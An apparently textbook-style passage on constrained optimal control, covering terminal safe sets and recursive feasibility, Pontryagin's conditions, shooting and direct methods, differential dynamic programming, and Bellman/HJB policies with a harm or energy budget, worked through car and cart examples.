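After half a second of coasting, the car is 8 m from the wall and needs 8 m to stop. After one second it is 6 m away and still needs 8 m, so a crash is inevitable. But the planner still finds a plan that meets its constraint, because under full braking the car reaches the wall just as the 2 seconds run out, travelling at 2 m/s. The planner first fails to find a plan a second later, when the car is 2.5 m from the wall and travelling at 3 m/s. The car hits the wall one second after that.

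Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ran a simulation of this kind with braking at 10 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds. They compared the states from which the planner could find a plan with the states from which its driving stayed safe indefinitely. With a horizon of only a few steps, the planner accepted states from which a crash was already inevitable, and it also crashed from some states where the car could have stopped. As they lengthened the horizon, the set of accepted states shrank and the set of indefinitely safe states grew. At ten steps, both nearly matched the set given by the stopping distance.

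A long enough horizon therefore solves the problem for a car. Ours takes 4 seconds to stop from 4 m/s. If it can avoid the wall for 4 seconds, full braking would stop it within that time and before the wall, so it is safe. A planner that replans every second and plans 5 seconds ahead always leaves the car with the 4 safe seconds it needs. But a longer horizon makes each planning problem larger, and for a complicated system nobody may know how long the horizon must be.

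### Ending every plan in a safe set

The designer can require every plan to end in a terminal set S from which safety can be maintained, instead of looking further ahead. Every state in S must meet the constraints, and from each one some permitted control must keep the system in S. Control engineers call such a set control invariant. For the car, S could be the set of states where it has stopped short of the wall, or the larger set where v² ≤ 2y.

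With this requirement, if the planner finds a plan at the first step, a plan exists at every later step. The proof works by shifting the old plan forward. Suppose the planner has found controls u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that take the system through the states x₀, x₁, …, x_N, where every state meets the constraints and x_N is in S. The controller applies u₀. If the model is exact and there are no disturbances, the system arrives at x₁.

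The planner now needs N controls starting from x₁. It can reuse u₁, …, u_{N−1}, which take the system through x₂, …, x_N. These states met the constraints in the old plan, so they still do. It needs one more control at the end. Since x_N is in S, some permitted control takes the system from x_N to a state in S, which meets the constraints by the definition of S. With this control added, the shifted plan has the right length, meets every constraint and ends in S.

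The new planning problem therefore has at least one solution. The optimizer may choose a different plan with a lower objective value, but that plan also has to end in S, so the same argument applies at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) sets out the argument for linear systems, and *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) uses it with a terminal set computed from data. The argument depends on an exact model and constraints that do not change between steps.

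If S is the set of states where v² ≤ 2y, the car's planner can keep its 2-second horizon. Coasting for 2 seconds is no longer allowed, because it ends 2 m from the wall at 4 m/s, which is outside S. If the planner chooses one braking level for each second, it has to brake at about 0.47 m/s² or more in the first. Braking at that minimum leaves the car 6.23 m from the wall at 3.53 m/s after one second, and full braking from there stops it just at the wall.

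For a limit on accumulated harm, the terminal set S must contain only states where the robot can remain without further harm and with a nonnegative remaining budget. Standing still may not be enough, because harm can continue to accumulate. For example, a robot that receives 2 units of radiation per minute and is 3 minutes from the door needs at least 6 units of remaining budget and a plan that reaches the door. When the run has a fixed final time and every plan extends to it, the end-point constraint replaces the terminal set. The unused part of the old plan is then always feasible without adding steps at the end.

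A small terminal set can rule out good plans, or even every plan. Suppose the car's designer is cautious and requires every plan to end with the car at rest. With a 2-second horizon, no plan is possible because the car takes 4 seconds to stop, even though it has plenty of room. With a 4-second horizon, the only plan is full braking from the start. If the cost is the square of the braking summed over time, this plan has a cost of 4. Braking at 0.8 m/s² for 5 seconds would also stop the car at the wall, with a cost of only 3.2, but that plan is one second longer than the horizon.

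A larger terminal set reduces both kinds of loss. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* notes that if S is the largest control invariant set, the planner accepts every state in S as a starting point, so it rejects no state from which safety was possible. Finding that set is the same problem as finding the feasible set for an endless run. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) says that control invariant sets are extremely difficult, if not impossible, to compute for nonlinear systems. Designers can avoid the calculation by using states of rest as the terminal set, but the controller may then work from far fewer states.

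Yang and colleagues measured the effect of a set that is too small. They required the distance to the obstacle to be at least kv², where k = 0.05 gives the true stopping distance for their brakes. A value of k = 0.5 would be correct if the brakes had a tenth of their real strength. With this larger value, the controller accepted far fewer starting states and braked at once in situations where the car with k = 0.05 kept its speed for a while.

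The guarantee can fail when the system is disturbed, because the shifted plan starts from the predicted state x₁ and the system arrives somewhere else. Suppose the car is 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s, exactly on the edge of the set v² ≤ 2y, and its brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² instead of the 1 m/s² the planner assumed. It then needs 8.9 m to stop and hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to leave room in every plan for the worst deviation and choose a terminal set that the system can stay in despite it. Using 0.9 m/s² in the stopping rule would have made the planner brake earlier, but it would also have ruled out some states from which a car braking at 1 m/s² could have stopped.

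## Finding the best plan from one starting point

Many plans usually meet the constraints from a feasible start, and the next task is to find the one that minimizes the objective. Pontryagin's maximum principle turns this task into solving a set of differential equations in which the values of some variables are known at the start of the run and others at the end.

### Pontryagin's conditions

The problem is to minimise the total cost, which consists of a running cost L and a terminal cost K. The plan must follow the dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u) from a given starting state and satisfy the terminal constraint ψ(x(T)) = 0 at a fixed final time T. The function ψ has one component for each end condition. For the cart that must stop at position 1, the components are q(T) − 1 and v(T).

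The Hamiltonian adds the immediate cost of a control to its effect on later cost:

H(x, u, p) = L(x, u) + p · f(x, u).

The costate p has one component for each state variable. Where the value function V is smooth, p equals the gradient of V along the optimal path, so p · f is the rate at which the state's motion changes the remaining cost.

If a plan is optimal, then apart from some degenerate cases there is a costate p(t) and a list of multipliers ν, one for each end condition, such that:

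- the state follows dx/dt = f(x, u) from the given start and ends with ψ(x(T)) = 0
- the costate follows dp/dt = −∂H/∂x
- at each time, u(t) minimises H over all permitted controls, with x(t) and p(t) held fixed
- at the final time, p(T) = ∇K + ψₓᵀν, where ψₓ is the matrix of derivatives of ψ.

The last line is the transversality condition. Liberzon uses the opposite sign for the costate, so his optimal control maximises H, which is why the result is called the maximum principle.

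Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains the conditions by changing the control slightly, by δu, and following the effect on the cost. The state changes by δx, and after an integration by parts the change in cost is

(∇K − p(T)) · δx(T) + ∫₀ᵀ [(∂H/∂x + dp/dt) · δx + ∂H/∂u · δu] dt.

The costate equation makes the δx term inside the integral vanish, leaving only the direct effect of the control. At an optimum, this effect must be zero if u can move in either direction. The term outside the integral must also vanish for every final displacement δx(T) that the terminal constraint allows.

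If the constraint fixes a component of the final state, that component of δx(T) is zero and the term vanishes for any value of the costate. We therefore have to find the final costate value that brings the state to its target. If a component is unconstrained, its displacement can be positive or negative, so its final costate must equal the derivative of the terminal cost, or zero if there is no terminal cost. In Liberzon's words, "the freer the state, the less free the costate". Each end condition on the state replaces one on the costate, so the number of equations matches the number of unknowns.

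A constraint can also tie several components together. The car in the previous section started 10 m from a wall at 4 m/s, and its 2-second plans had to end in the safe set v² ≤ 2y, where y is the distance to the wall. The optimal plan ends on the edge of that set, so the constraint is ψ = v²/2 − y = 0. Transversality then sets the final costates to −ν for distance and νv(T) for speed, so both depend on the same unknown number ν. If the cost is half the integral of squared braking, the solution has ν ≈ 0.19, and the braking falls steadily from 0.87 to 0.49 m/s². The car ends the plan 3.48 m from the wall at 2.64 m/s.

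Lee's calculation relies on small changes in u and on derivatives with respect to u. Liberzon explains that Pontryagin's proof needs neither, so the conditions also hold for bounded controls and for costs such as the integral of |u|, even though |u| has no derivative at zero.

### The cart with a fixed and a free final velocity

The cart starts at rest at 0 and must be at rest at 1 after one second. We now take L = u²/2, which halves the cost used earlier but leaves the best plan unchanged. The Hamiltonian is

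H = u²/2 + p_q v + p_v u.

Since q does not appear in H, p_q is constant. The costate of velocity follows dp_v/dt = −p_q, so it is a straight line in time. Minimising H over u gives u = −p_v, and so the force is also a straight line:

u(t) = −p_v(0) + p_q t.

Both end conditions are fixed, so transversality says nothing about the costate, and we find its two unknown numbers from the end conditions. The final velocity is the integral of the force, −p_v(0) + p_q/2, which must be 0. The final position is the integral of (1 − t)u, because a push at time t has 1 − t seconds to act. This equals −p_v(0)/2 + p_q/6 and must be 1. The solution is p_q = −12 and p_v(0) = −6, so

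u(t) = 6 − 12t,

and the cost is 6.

If the cart may pass position 1 at any speed, transversality sets p_v(1) = 0. The force is then −p_q(1 − t), which takes the cart to −p_q/3. Setting this to 1 gives p_q = −3, so

u(t) = 3(1 − t),

at a cost of 1.5. The cart never brakes, and it reaches position 1 at a speed of 1.5.

We can connect the two results by fixing the final velocity at some value w. The minimum cost is then 6 − 6w + 2w². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so letting the cart finish at a velocity of 0.1 would lower the cost by about 0.6. The slope reaches zero at w = 1.5, which is the cart's final velocity when we leave it free. At that velocity no small change in w would lower the cost, which is what a zero costate means.

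The number 12 is the rate at which the minimum cost rises as the target moves further away. For a target at distance d the minimum cost is 6d², whose derivative at d = 1 is 12. Moving the target to 1.01 raises the cost from 6 to 6.1206. The costate p_q is −12, and its sign is negative because a cart that starts slightly further forward has less distance to cover. If the final velocity is free, the minimum cost is 1.5d² and the rate at d = 1 is 3.

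Rewarding distance can produce the same plan as requiring a fixed final position. In an example from Lemos's *Equality constraint in the terminal state*, a cart has no required destination, and the objective is a reward of 1 per unit of distance minus half the integral of u², where u is the force. The best force over one second is u = 1 − t. Raising the reward to 3 per unit of distance triples the force and takes the cart exactly to position 1.

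The Hamiltonian H is the rate at which the optimal cost changes with the length of the run, T. Along the plan 6 − 12t, H stays at −18, which matches the derivative with respect to T of Lee's cost formula, 6d²/T³, at d = T = 1. An extra hundredth of a second would lower the cost by about 0.18. If T were free, an optimal plan would require H = 0. The cost keeps falling as T grows, so no finite T meets this condition, and the problem without a deadline has no optimal plan.

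### The costate of a budget

Now add a remaining budget z with dz/dt = −l(x, u) and the end condition z(T) ≥ 0. The Hamiltonian becomes

H = L + p · f − p_z l.

Neither the running cost nor the dynamics depends on z, so ∂H/∂z = 0 and p_z is constant. Liberzon uses the same reasoning for a state that records time, and Cliff finds a constant costate for the state he adds to convert a terminal cost.

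Because the end condition is an inequality, transversality also fixes the sign of p_z, giving p_z = −λ with λ ≥ 0. If budget is left over at the end, a slightly larger budget would change nothing, so λ = 0 and the plan is the one we would have chosen without the limit. If the plan uses the whole budget, λ can be positive. The control then minimises L + λl + p · f at each moment, with the same weight λ on each unit of harm throughout the run. The next section treats this weight as a derivative of V.

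For the cart with a fuel cap of 2.5, fuel use is |u|, so the control minimises u²/2 + λ|u| + p_v u. If |p_v| is below λ, the best force is zero, because the fuel term λ|u| would outweigh any reduction from p_v u. Otherwise the force has the opposite sign to p_v and size |p_v| − λ. Since p_v changes linearly over time and crosses zero halfway through, the cart pushes, coasts and then brakes.

Solving for the end conditions gives λ ≈ 5.56, and the cart coasts from t = 0.3 to t = 0.7. Raising the cap by 0.01 would reduce the objective by about 0.05. With a cap of 3.5, the control would be 6 − 12t, 0.5 of the cap would be left unused, and λ would be 0.

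The costate stays constant only while the constraint z ≥ 0 is inactive before the end. If a budget can only fall, it is enough to impose this constraint at the end, but a budget that can be recharged needs it throughout. Suppose a robot's battery reaches zero just before a charging point. An extra unit of charge at the start would relieve that shortage and might also help later, while an extra unit after the charging point could only help later. The value of an extra unit of charge therefore falls or stays the same when the robot passes the point where the constraint was active.

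### When the cost drops out

The full principle also attaches a multiplier p₀ to the cost, so that H = p₀L + p · f. Here p₀ ≥ 0, and p₀ and p are never both zero. If p₀ is positive, dividing by it gives the conditions above. A problem is abnormal if p₀ has to be zero. The running cost then disappears from the conditions, and the constraints alone determine the plan.

Suppose the cart's motor can't exceed a force of 4. Lee derives the shortest time for a trip from rest to rest, 2√(d/u_max), which here is exactly one second. The only feasible plan is therefore to push with force 4 for half a second and then brake with force 4 for half a second. This plan is optimal for any cost because no other plan is feasible.

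With p₀ = 1 and the cost u²/2, the conditions have no solution. They require a force of −p_v, limited to the range −4 to 4. Since p_v is linear in time, that force can only change sign gradually, but the only feasible plan jumps from 4 to −4. With p₀ = 0, the control minimises p_v u, and p_v = t − ½ gives the correct plan.

Problems close to an abnormal one are also awkward, because their multipliers are very large. With a force limit of 6 or more, the multiplier is 12, which is the rate at which the minimum of the objective rises per unit of distance as the target moves further away. It rises to 30 with a limit of 4.1, to 93 with a limit of 4.01 and to about 290 with a limit of 4.001. A program that searches for the multipliers may produce ever larger values and never converge.

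A safety limit causes the same difficulty if the starting budget is barely sufficient. The moving point at x = 1 with 2 units of time needs a budget of at least 0.5, and with exactly 0.5 its only feasible control is a steady −0.5. Suppose the task is to minimize the integral of x, so moving early is better. The multiplier λ is then 1.3 with a budget of 0.6, 4.1 with 0.51 and 13 with 0.501, and no finite λ works at 0.5. Setting the budget as low as the task allows therefore makes the problem abnormal, or close to it.

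Liberzon notes that abnormality (p₀ = 0) can't occur if the final state is free. Transversality then gives p(T) = p₀∇K, so if p₀ were zero, p would be zero too, and the maximum principle doesn't allow both to be zero.

### Shooting

Most problems cannot be solved by hand, and shooting is the most direct way to solve Pontryagin's conditions by computer. The program guesses the costate at time 0, integrates the state and costate equations forward while choosing u to minimise H, and checks how far the result is from meeting the conditions at time T. It then corrects the guess, usually by Newton's method, which estimates how this error would change with each component of the guess.

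With a guess of zero for both costates, the cart stays at position 0, one unit short of its target. Its end state depends linearly on the guess, so a single Newton step finds the correct values, −12 and −6.

Longer or nonlinear problems can be very sensitive to the guess. An example is the system dx/dt = u with cost ½∫(x² + u²) dt, a special case of one that Lee works through. The conditions give dx/dt = −p and dp/dt = −x. One solution of these equations decays like e⁻ᵗ and another grows like eᵗ. Any error in the initial costate adds some of the growing solution. An error of 0.001 shifts the final state by about 11 after 10 seconds and by more than 240,000 after 20. The failure is usually visible, since the simulated run diverges or the miss at time T stops shrinking.

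*A Transformer-based Approach for Real-time Multi-agent Path Planning with Varying Initial/Final Conditions* (2026) cites this sensitivity as the reason for replacing repeated shooting with a learned method. A more established remedy is continuation, where the program solves an easy version of the problem and gradually changes it into the real one, using each solution as the next guess. *Numerical solving of an optimal control problem in large time horizon* (2025) applies it to guiding an aerial vehicle. The continuation took 150 seconds, and shooting then converged almost at once from the resulting guess. But the method solved a smoothed version of the problem, and its solution scored about 230 on the original objective, where lower is better. A direct method applied to the problem without smoothing scored about 210.

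Another remedy, called multiple shooting, is to split the run into short pieces and guess the state and costate at the start of each. The program adds equations that make the end of each piece meet the start of the next, and an error can grow only over one piece before the program corrects it.

*Pontryagin-Bellman Differential Dynamic Programming for Low-Thrust Trajectory Optimization with Path Constraints* (2025) measured the benefit of splitting a run into stages, using a method that combines Pontryagin's conditions with dynamic programming. On a one-revolution spacecraft transfer, the method with five stages converged from 72% of 500 random guesses, twice the rate of single shooting. With one stage, it did worse than single shooting. More stages didn't always help. On a two-revolution transfer, the method converged from 49% of the guesses with five stages and 40% with ten.

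With path constraints, the designer also has to know the sequence of phases in the solution before setting up the equations, as Graichen, Petit and Kugi note in *Transformation of optimal control problems with a state constraint*. Under a speed limit of 1.2, for example, the cart accelerates, cruises at the limit and brakes, and each phase has its own equations. Graichen, Petit and Kugi avoid this requirement by writing the limited quantity as a function that levels off at its bounds, so the constraint holds automatically. They also add a small penalty on the new control and solve the problem repeatedly while reducing the penalty.

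If the final state is free, the program doesn't need to guess the initial costate. In each round, it can simulate the state forward under its current plan, integrate the costate backward from p(T) = ∇K, and adjust u at each time to lower H. Feng and Lu (2026) prove in *Mirror Descent for Deterministic Optimal Control* that a method of this kind converges. Under convexity assumptions, the excess cost after n rounds is at most proportional to 1/n, and shrinks geometrically if the cost includes a suitable regularising term on the control. With a terminal constraint, p(T) also contains the unknown ν, so these results don't apply directly. An outer loop has to find ν, or the designer has to replace the constraint with a penalty.

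### Direct transcription

Direct transcription, which Kelly teaches, avoids the costate equations. The program divides the run into steps and treats the state and control at each step as unknowns. It imposes the dynamics as equations between neighbouring steps, adds ψ = 0 as an equation on the last state, and passes everything to a general optimisation solver. For the cart, this gives a small problem with linear equations and a quadratic cost.

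Suppose the force is constant within each step. With two steps, the best plan is 4 and then −4, at a cost of 8. With ten steps the cost is 6.06, and with N steps it is 6/(1 − 1/N²), which approaches the exact value of 6.

Graichen and colleagues write that direct methods tolerate poor initial guesses and handle constraints efficiently. They add that methods based on Pontryagin's conditions converge fast near the solution and give very accurate results, which makes them attractive in aerospace. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) uses both kinds of method. In the problems it considers, the direct method tended to do worse when some controls could take only discrete values.

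A transcribed plan satisfies the constraint in the discretised model, which may not be accurate enough. Euler's rule, the simplest discretisation, assumes that the cart keeps the speed it has at the start of each step until the step ends. With ten steps and a free final velocity, the solver finds a plan that ends at exactly 1 by this rule, but the same forces would take a real cart to 1.08. With a limit on accumulated harm, an error of this kind could mean that the plan exceeds the limit while the solver reports no excess.

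The solver gives no warning, because the plan satisfies all its equations. To find the error, the designer has to simulate the plan with much smaller steps, or repeat the calculation on a finer grid and see whether the answer changes. Path constraints need the same check, because a robot can be outside an obstacle at two neighbouring grid points and inside it between them.

On nonlinear problems, the solver can also get stuck at a plan that violates the constraints and that no small change improves. It then reports the problem as infeasible, although a quite different plan might satisfy the constraints. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence of infeasibility than the feasible-set calculations in the previous section, which cover every plan.

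### Differential dynamic programming

Differential dynamic programming (DDP) also starts from a complete plan and improves it, but it uses the fact that each state depends only on the one before. It simulates the current plan, then works backward through it, fitting a quadratic approximation to the value function around the path. It uses this approximation to correct the control at each time, then simulates again.

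Sun, Theodorou and Tsiotras, in *Continuous-Time Differential Dynamic Programming with Terminal Constraints*, handle ψ(x(T)) = 0 by adding ν · ψ to the terminal cost and approximating V as a function of both x and ν. The correction is

δu = l + Kₓδx + K_νδν.

Here l is a fixed change to the plan, Kₓ adjusts the plan for deviations in the state, and K_ν adjusts it for changes in the multiplier ν. Each round also updates ν, and the rounds continue until the final state is within a tolerance of the target.

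A rocket example from Sun and colleagues shows how the method can fail. The rocket must reach an altitude of 100,000 at time 100 with no vertical speed and as much horizontal speed as possible, and the control is the angle of its thrust. To compute a correction, the program divides by the second derivative of H with respect to u. If it approximates the dynamics only to first order, this derivative is proportional to the cosine of the thrust angle, which is zero for vertical thrust, and the corrections then become enormous. Sun and colleagues had to cut each control correction to a tenth, and the method took 45 rounds to meet the end conditions. When they included the second-order terms of the dynamics, they could take full steps and needed 6 rounds.

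Redundant end conditions cause another failure. If a designer requires both q(T) = 1 and 2q(T) = 2, the second condition doesn't change the plan, but the equation for the two multipliers has infinitely many solutions. Redundancy can be much harder to spot in a robot with many joints and contacts. *Endpoint-Explicit Differential Dynamic Programming via Exact Resolution* (Parilli, Martinez and Mastalli, 2025) separates out the combinations of multipliers that the conditions leave undetermined and solves only for the rest.

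They designed the method for robots that must meet end conditions precisely and compute plans quickly, because they consider penalties and inexact treatments inadequate for such robots. Near a solution, the method converges quadratically, so each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits. They used it to compute handstands, flips and a monkey-bar manoeuvre for the humanoid robot Talos, with hand or foot placements as the end conditions, and released the code in the open-source library Crocoddyl.

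Other recent work deals with poor starting plans. *Line-Search Filter Differential Dynamic Programming for Optimal Control with Nonlinear Equality Constraints* (2025) combines DDP with a filter, a rule that compares a new plan's cost and constraint violation with those of earlier plans instead of merging them into one score. *Global Convergence of a Line-Search Filter Differential Dynamic Programming Method* (2026) analyses the method's convergence from distant starting plans and extends the method to inequality constraints. Global convergence here means reaching a plan that satisfies the first-order conditions from a wide range of starts, but that plan may not have the lowest cost. The basic formulation allows no more constraints at a step than there are controls, so the cart's two end conditions don't fit it directly.

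These methods may pass through plans that violate the constraints before they converge. *Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (Jin, Mou and Pappas, 2021) instead adds a barrier to the cost. For a budget, the barrier would be −ε ln z(T), and it keeps every intermediate plan within the cap. The budget's costate is then −ε/z(T), which approaches −λ as the method reduces ε. For the cart with 2.5 units of fuel, ε = 0.1 leaves about 0.02 unused. The guarantee holds for the modeled system, and the method needs a starting plan that meets the inequality constraints with some margin.

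### Limits of the conditions

Every optimal plan satisfies Pontryagin's conditions, but in most problems a plan can satisfy them without being optimal. For example, a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may have a plan on each side that satisfies the conditions, and the conditions don't determine which is better. The cart is an exception, because its dynamics are linear and its cost function is convex, so only the best plan satisfies the conditions. Liberzon also warns that an optimal plan may not exist, in which case satisfying the conditions doesn't show that a plan is optimal.

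All these methods need a model of the dynamics and its derivatives with respect to the state. The filter method requires functions that are twice continuously differentiable, and Jin and colleagues require three derivatives. A robot's foot can change velocity abruptly when it hits the ground, so the designer has to treat the impact separately or smooth it. If the derivatives are correct for the model but the model is wrong, the plan can miss its target with no sign of trouble in the calculation. For example, if a cart's mass is 1.1 instead of 1, the plan 6 − 12t brings it to rest at 0.91 instead of 1.

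The answer also applies to only one starting state. The costate gives the slope of V along the planned path, which is enough to estimate the effect of a small change in position or budget. DDP's gains Kₓ turn this local information into a feedback rule, but the rule is reliable only near the path. If the start is far from the path, or the budget runs down much faster than planned, the program must solve the problem again.

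## Turning the plan into a policy that depends on the remaining budget

Dynamic programming computes a control for every augmented state (x, z) in advance, so a robot does not have to solve the problem again after each disturbance. If it strays from its path or uses its budget faster than expected, it applies the control computed for its new state.

### The Bellman equation with a budget

Take a system without randomness that moves in time steps. In state x with remaining budget z, a control u costs L(x, u), uses l(x, u) of the budget and leads to a next state x'. The value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

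V(x, z) = minᵤ {L(x, u) + V(x', z − l(x, u))}.

At an acceptable end state with z ≥ 0, V equals the terminal cost. V is infinite at every state with z < 0 and at every end state outside the target. By the equation, it is also infinite at any state whose controls all lead to states where V is infinite. V is therefore finite exactly on the feasible set, which contains the states from which some policy can meet the constraint. If the run has a fixed length, V also depends on the number of steps left.

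Suppose a delivery robot has a radiation budget. At the last junction before its destination, a short road takes 2 minutes and uses 1 unit of the budget, and a long road takes 5 minutes and uses none. The shortest time from the junction to the destination is then 2 minutes if the robot has at least 1 unit left, and 5 minutes if it has less.

The robot first reaches a fork, where two roads lead to the junction. The fast road takes 2 minutes and uses 1 unit, and the slow road takes 4 minutes and uses none. If the robot has 1 unit at the fork, the fast road leaves it nothing for the junction, and the trip takes 2 + 5 = 7 minutes. The slow road takes the total to 4 + 2 = 6, so the robot should save its unit for the junction. With 2 units it can take the fast road at both the fork and the junction and arrive in 4 minutes, and with none it needs 9.

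The program calculates the values at the junction first, then uses them at the fork. On a larger map the right order is less obvious, but the budget can determine it. Takei and colleagues point out that if every move uses some budget, the value at each budget level depends only on values at lower levels. The program can then work upwards from zero and calculate each value once. If some moves use no budget, states on the same level can depend on each other, and the program must solve an ordinary shortest-path problem on each level before moving up.

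Many augmented states need no calculation on the larger graph. From the first location in Takei and colleagues' example, the lowest-cost route has a cost of 8 and requires a budget of 5. The route that uses the least budget requires 2 and has a cost of 10. The value is therefore 8 with a budget of 5 or more, 10 with a budget of 2, and infinite with a budget below 2. Only the values for budgets between 2 and 5 remain unknown. Across the example's eight locations and four budget levels, this reasoning leaves two of the 32 augmented states to calculate.

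In a random system, the equation replaces V(x', z − l) with its expected value over the possible next states. If one possible outcome has an infinite value, the average is infinite, however small that outcome's probability, so the minimum excludes any control that risks a violation. Sootla and colleagues thus obtain an almost-sure constraint from an equation about averages. For computation, they replace the infinite cost with a large finite number n. They prove that, under mild continuity conditions, the optimal policy for each n depends only on x and z, and the value function rises towards the one with infinite cost as n grows.

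### The equation in continuous time

Over a short time h, the state changes by f(x, u)h and the budget by −l(x, u)h. The Bellman equation becomes

V(t, x, z) = minᵤ {L(x, u)h + V(t + h, x + f(x, u)h, z − l(x, u)h)}.

If V is smooth, the last term is approximately V(t, x, z) plus h times its rate of change. Subtracting V(t, x, z) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation:

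∂V/∂t + minᵤ {L(x, u) + ∇ₓV · f(x, u) − l(x, u) ∂V/∂z} = 0.

At the final time, V(T, x, z) = K(x) if x meets the end condition and z ≥ 0, and V is infinite otherwise. The expression in braces is the Hamiltonian from the previous section, with ∇ₓV as the costate of x and −∂V/∂z as the multiplier λ. If the run ends when the system reaches its target, and nothing else depends on time, ∂V/∂t is zero.

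Kumar and Vladimirsky use a grid to solve the version with a free arrival time. They assume that the budget falls at a positive rate throughout the run, so their program can treat it like time and sweep upwards from z = 0, as on the graph. V never rises as z grows. Above some budget, which depends on x, the limit no longer matters and V stays constant, because the best unconstrained plan fits within the budget.

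Infinite values cause problems on a grid because averaging a finite neighbour with an infinite one gives infinity. One remedy is to first calculate m(x), the least further harm the run can incur from state x while meeting its other constraints. The program then allows only controls with l(x, u) + m(x') ≤ z, which keep the system in the feasible set.

Wang and colleagues take this approach to path constraints. They first compute the safe set, then minimize the task cost using only controls that keep the system inside it, and prove that this gives the same optimal cost as the original problem. Their proof that V solves the resulting HJB equation assumes that the set of safe controls doesn't jump in certain ways as the state changes. In a two-dimensional boat example, their controller was safer and performed better than the baselines.

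### What a hard end point does to the policy

Consider the simplest problem with a fixed end. The point moves with dx/dt = u, must be at x = 0 at time T, and pays ∫u² dt. There is no speed limit yet, and the energy is the objective rather than a budget. The section on feasibility found the least energy for this trip, so V(t, x) = x²/(T − t). The HJB equation asks for the u that minimizes u² + u ∂V/∂x, which is −½ ∂V/∂x. The policy is therefore

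u = −x/(T − t).

The factor 1/(T − t) is the gain, which is how much the policy changes the control per unit of position error. With 4 units of time left the gain is 0.25, with one unit left it is 1, and with 0.01 left it is 100. The gain grows without bound as t approaches T because less time remains to correct an error.

On an undisturbed path this growth has no visible effect. In an example with T = 4, Egwald Web Services shows that x shrinks exactly as fast as the gain grows, so the speed stays at a quarter of the starting distance. But if a disturbance shifts x by 0.1 with 0.01 units of time left, the policy requires a speed of 10. The gain also amplifies measurement errors, so a sensor error of 0.01 with 0.02 left changes the speed by 0.5 when no correction is needed.

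*On optimal terminal control* (Rose and Bronson, 1969) shows that the gain grows this way in any linear problem with a fixed time and end point. Near the end, the gain depends on the number of states and controls but hardly on the system's other parameters. For example, the cart's policy in the first section had gains of 6/(1 − t)² and 4/(1 − t). Friction on the track would barely change these gains near the end, because it has almost no effect over a very short time.

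The difficulty also appears in the equations, because at the final time V is zero at the target and infinite everywhere else, so a program that works backwards has no finite value to start from. In *Linear Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Fixed Terminal States*, Sun (2017) shows that for linear systems with quadratic costs, a problem with a penalty on the final state approximates the solution. For the moving point, a penalty of c times the squared final position gives u = −x/(T − t + 1/c), whose gain never exceeds c. With c = 100, a point that starts at x = 1 with 2 units of time ends at about 0.005. Sun also finds that the exact control depends on both the target and the current state. For a target r, the moving point's policy becomes u = (r − x)/(T − t).

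Dreyfus (1966), in *Control Problems with Linear Dynamics, Quadratic Criterion, and Linear Terminal Constraints*, uses a multiplier to keep the hard end point while avoiding the infinite values. In the present example, adding νx(T) to the cost makes the best speed a constant −ν/2, and choosing ν so that the path ends at zero gives ν = 2x/(T − t). Every quantity in the calculation is finite before the deadline, but the policy is the same as before, so its gain still grows as the deadline approaches.

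A real controller that reads the position every 0.1 units of time and holds the control constant between readings has a maximum gain of 10, which it reaches in the last step. With a speed limit of 1, the formula applies only in the feasible set, where |x| ≤ T − t.

### Least time with an energy budget

Now suppose the point has a speed limit of 1 and a budget that falls at the rate u². The point has no deadline, but it must reach x = 0 as soon as possible without exceeding its budget.

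At a constant speed s, the trip takes |x|/s and uses s² times that, or s|x|. The budget therefore allows a speed of at most z/|x|, and the speed limit allows at most 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality from the section on feasibility rules out anything faster at a varying speed, because any trip to 0 in time τ uses at least x²/τ. The result is

V(x, z) = max(|x|, x²/z), with speed min(1, z/|x|) towards the target.

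To check this against the HJB equation, take x > 0. Time costs 1 per unit of time, so the equation is

min over |u| ≤ 1 of {1 + u ∂V/∂x − u² ∂V/∂z} = 0.

If z > x, the speed limit binds and V = x. The expression is then 1 + u, which falls to zero at u = −1. If z < x, the budget binds and V = x²/z, whose derivatives are 2x/z and −x²/z². The expression becomes

1 + 2xu/z + x²u²/z² = (1 + xu/z)².

A square can't be negative, and this one is zero at u = −z/x, the speed that the policy gives.

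The square also gives the rate at which a wrong speed loses time. At x = 2 with z = 1, the best speed is 0.5. At full speed the square equals 1, so the point loses about 1 unit of time per unit of time. After 0.1 units of time at full speed, it is at x = 1.9 with z = 0.9 and needs another 4.01 units, for a total of 4.11, compared with 4 for the best policy.

The best control at a given position depends on the remaining budget. The table gives three cases for x = 2. The last column shows how much time one more unit of budget would save at the current rate.

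| Budget z | Least time V | Speed | Price −∂V/∂z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 for a small cut, 0 for a small increase |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 16 |

A budget of 2 is just enough for the point to travel at full speed all the way, so a larger budget doesn't shorten the trip. Below 2, each halving of the budget halves the speed and doubles the time.

### A gust

The point starts at x = 2 with a budget of z = 1 and moves at speed 0.5. After 2 units of time, it is at x = 1 with a budget of 0.5. A gust then pushes it back to x = 1.5 without using any budget.

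The old plan continues at speed 0.5 for another 2 units of time. This uses the remaining budget of 0.5 but covers a distance of only 1, so the point stops at x = 0.5 with no budget left. The policy gives a new speed of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. At that speed the remaining trip takes 4.5 units of time and uses (1/3)² × 4.5 = 0.5, so the point reaches the target just as its budget runs out. The whole run takes 6.5 units of time instead of 4.

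Feedback on position alone would not have helped. The best speed on the undisturbed path is 0.5 at every position, so a policy trained on that path to choose speed from x still moves at 0.5 after the gust and stops at the same place as it would under the plan.

A designer who can't measure the budget could choose a slower fixed speed to leave a margin. At a speed of 0.4, the point uses 0.8 of its budget without the gust and exactly 1 with it. But without a gust it takes 5 units of time, compared with 4 under the budget-based policy, and any gust of more than 0.5 leaves it short of the target. The budget-based policy can still reach the target after a larger gust if some budget is left and there is no deadline.

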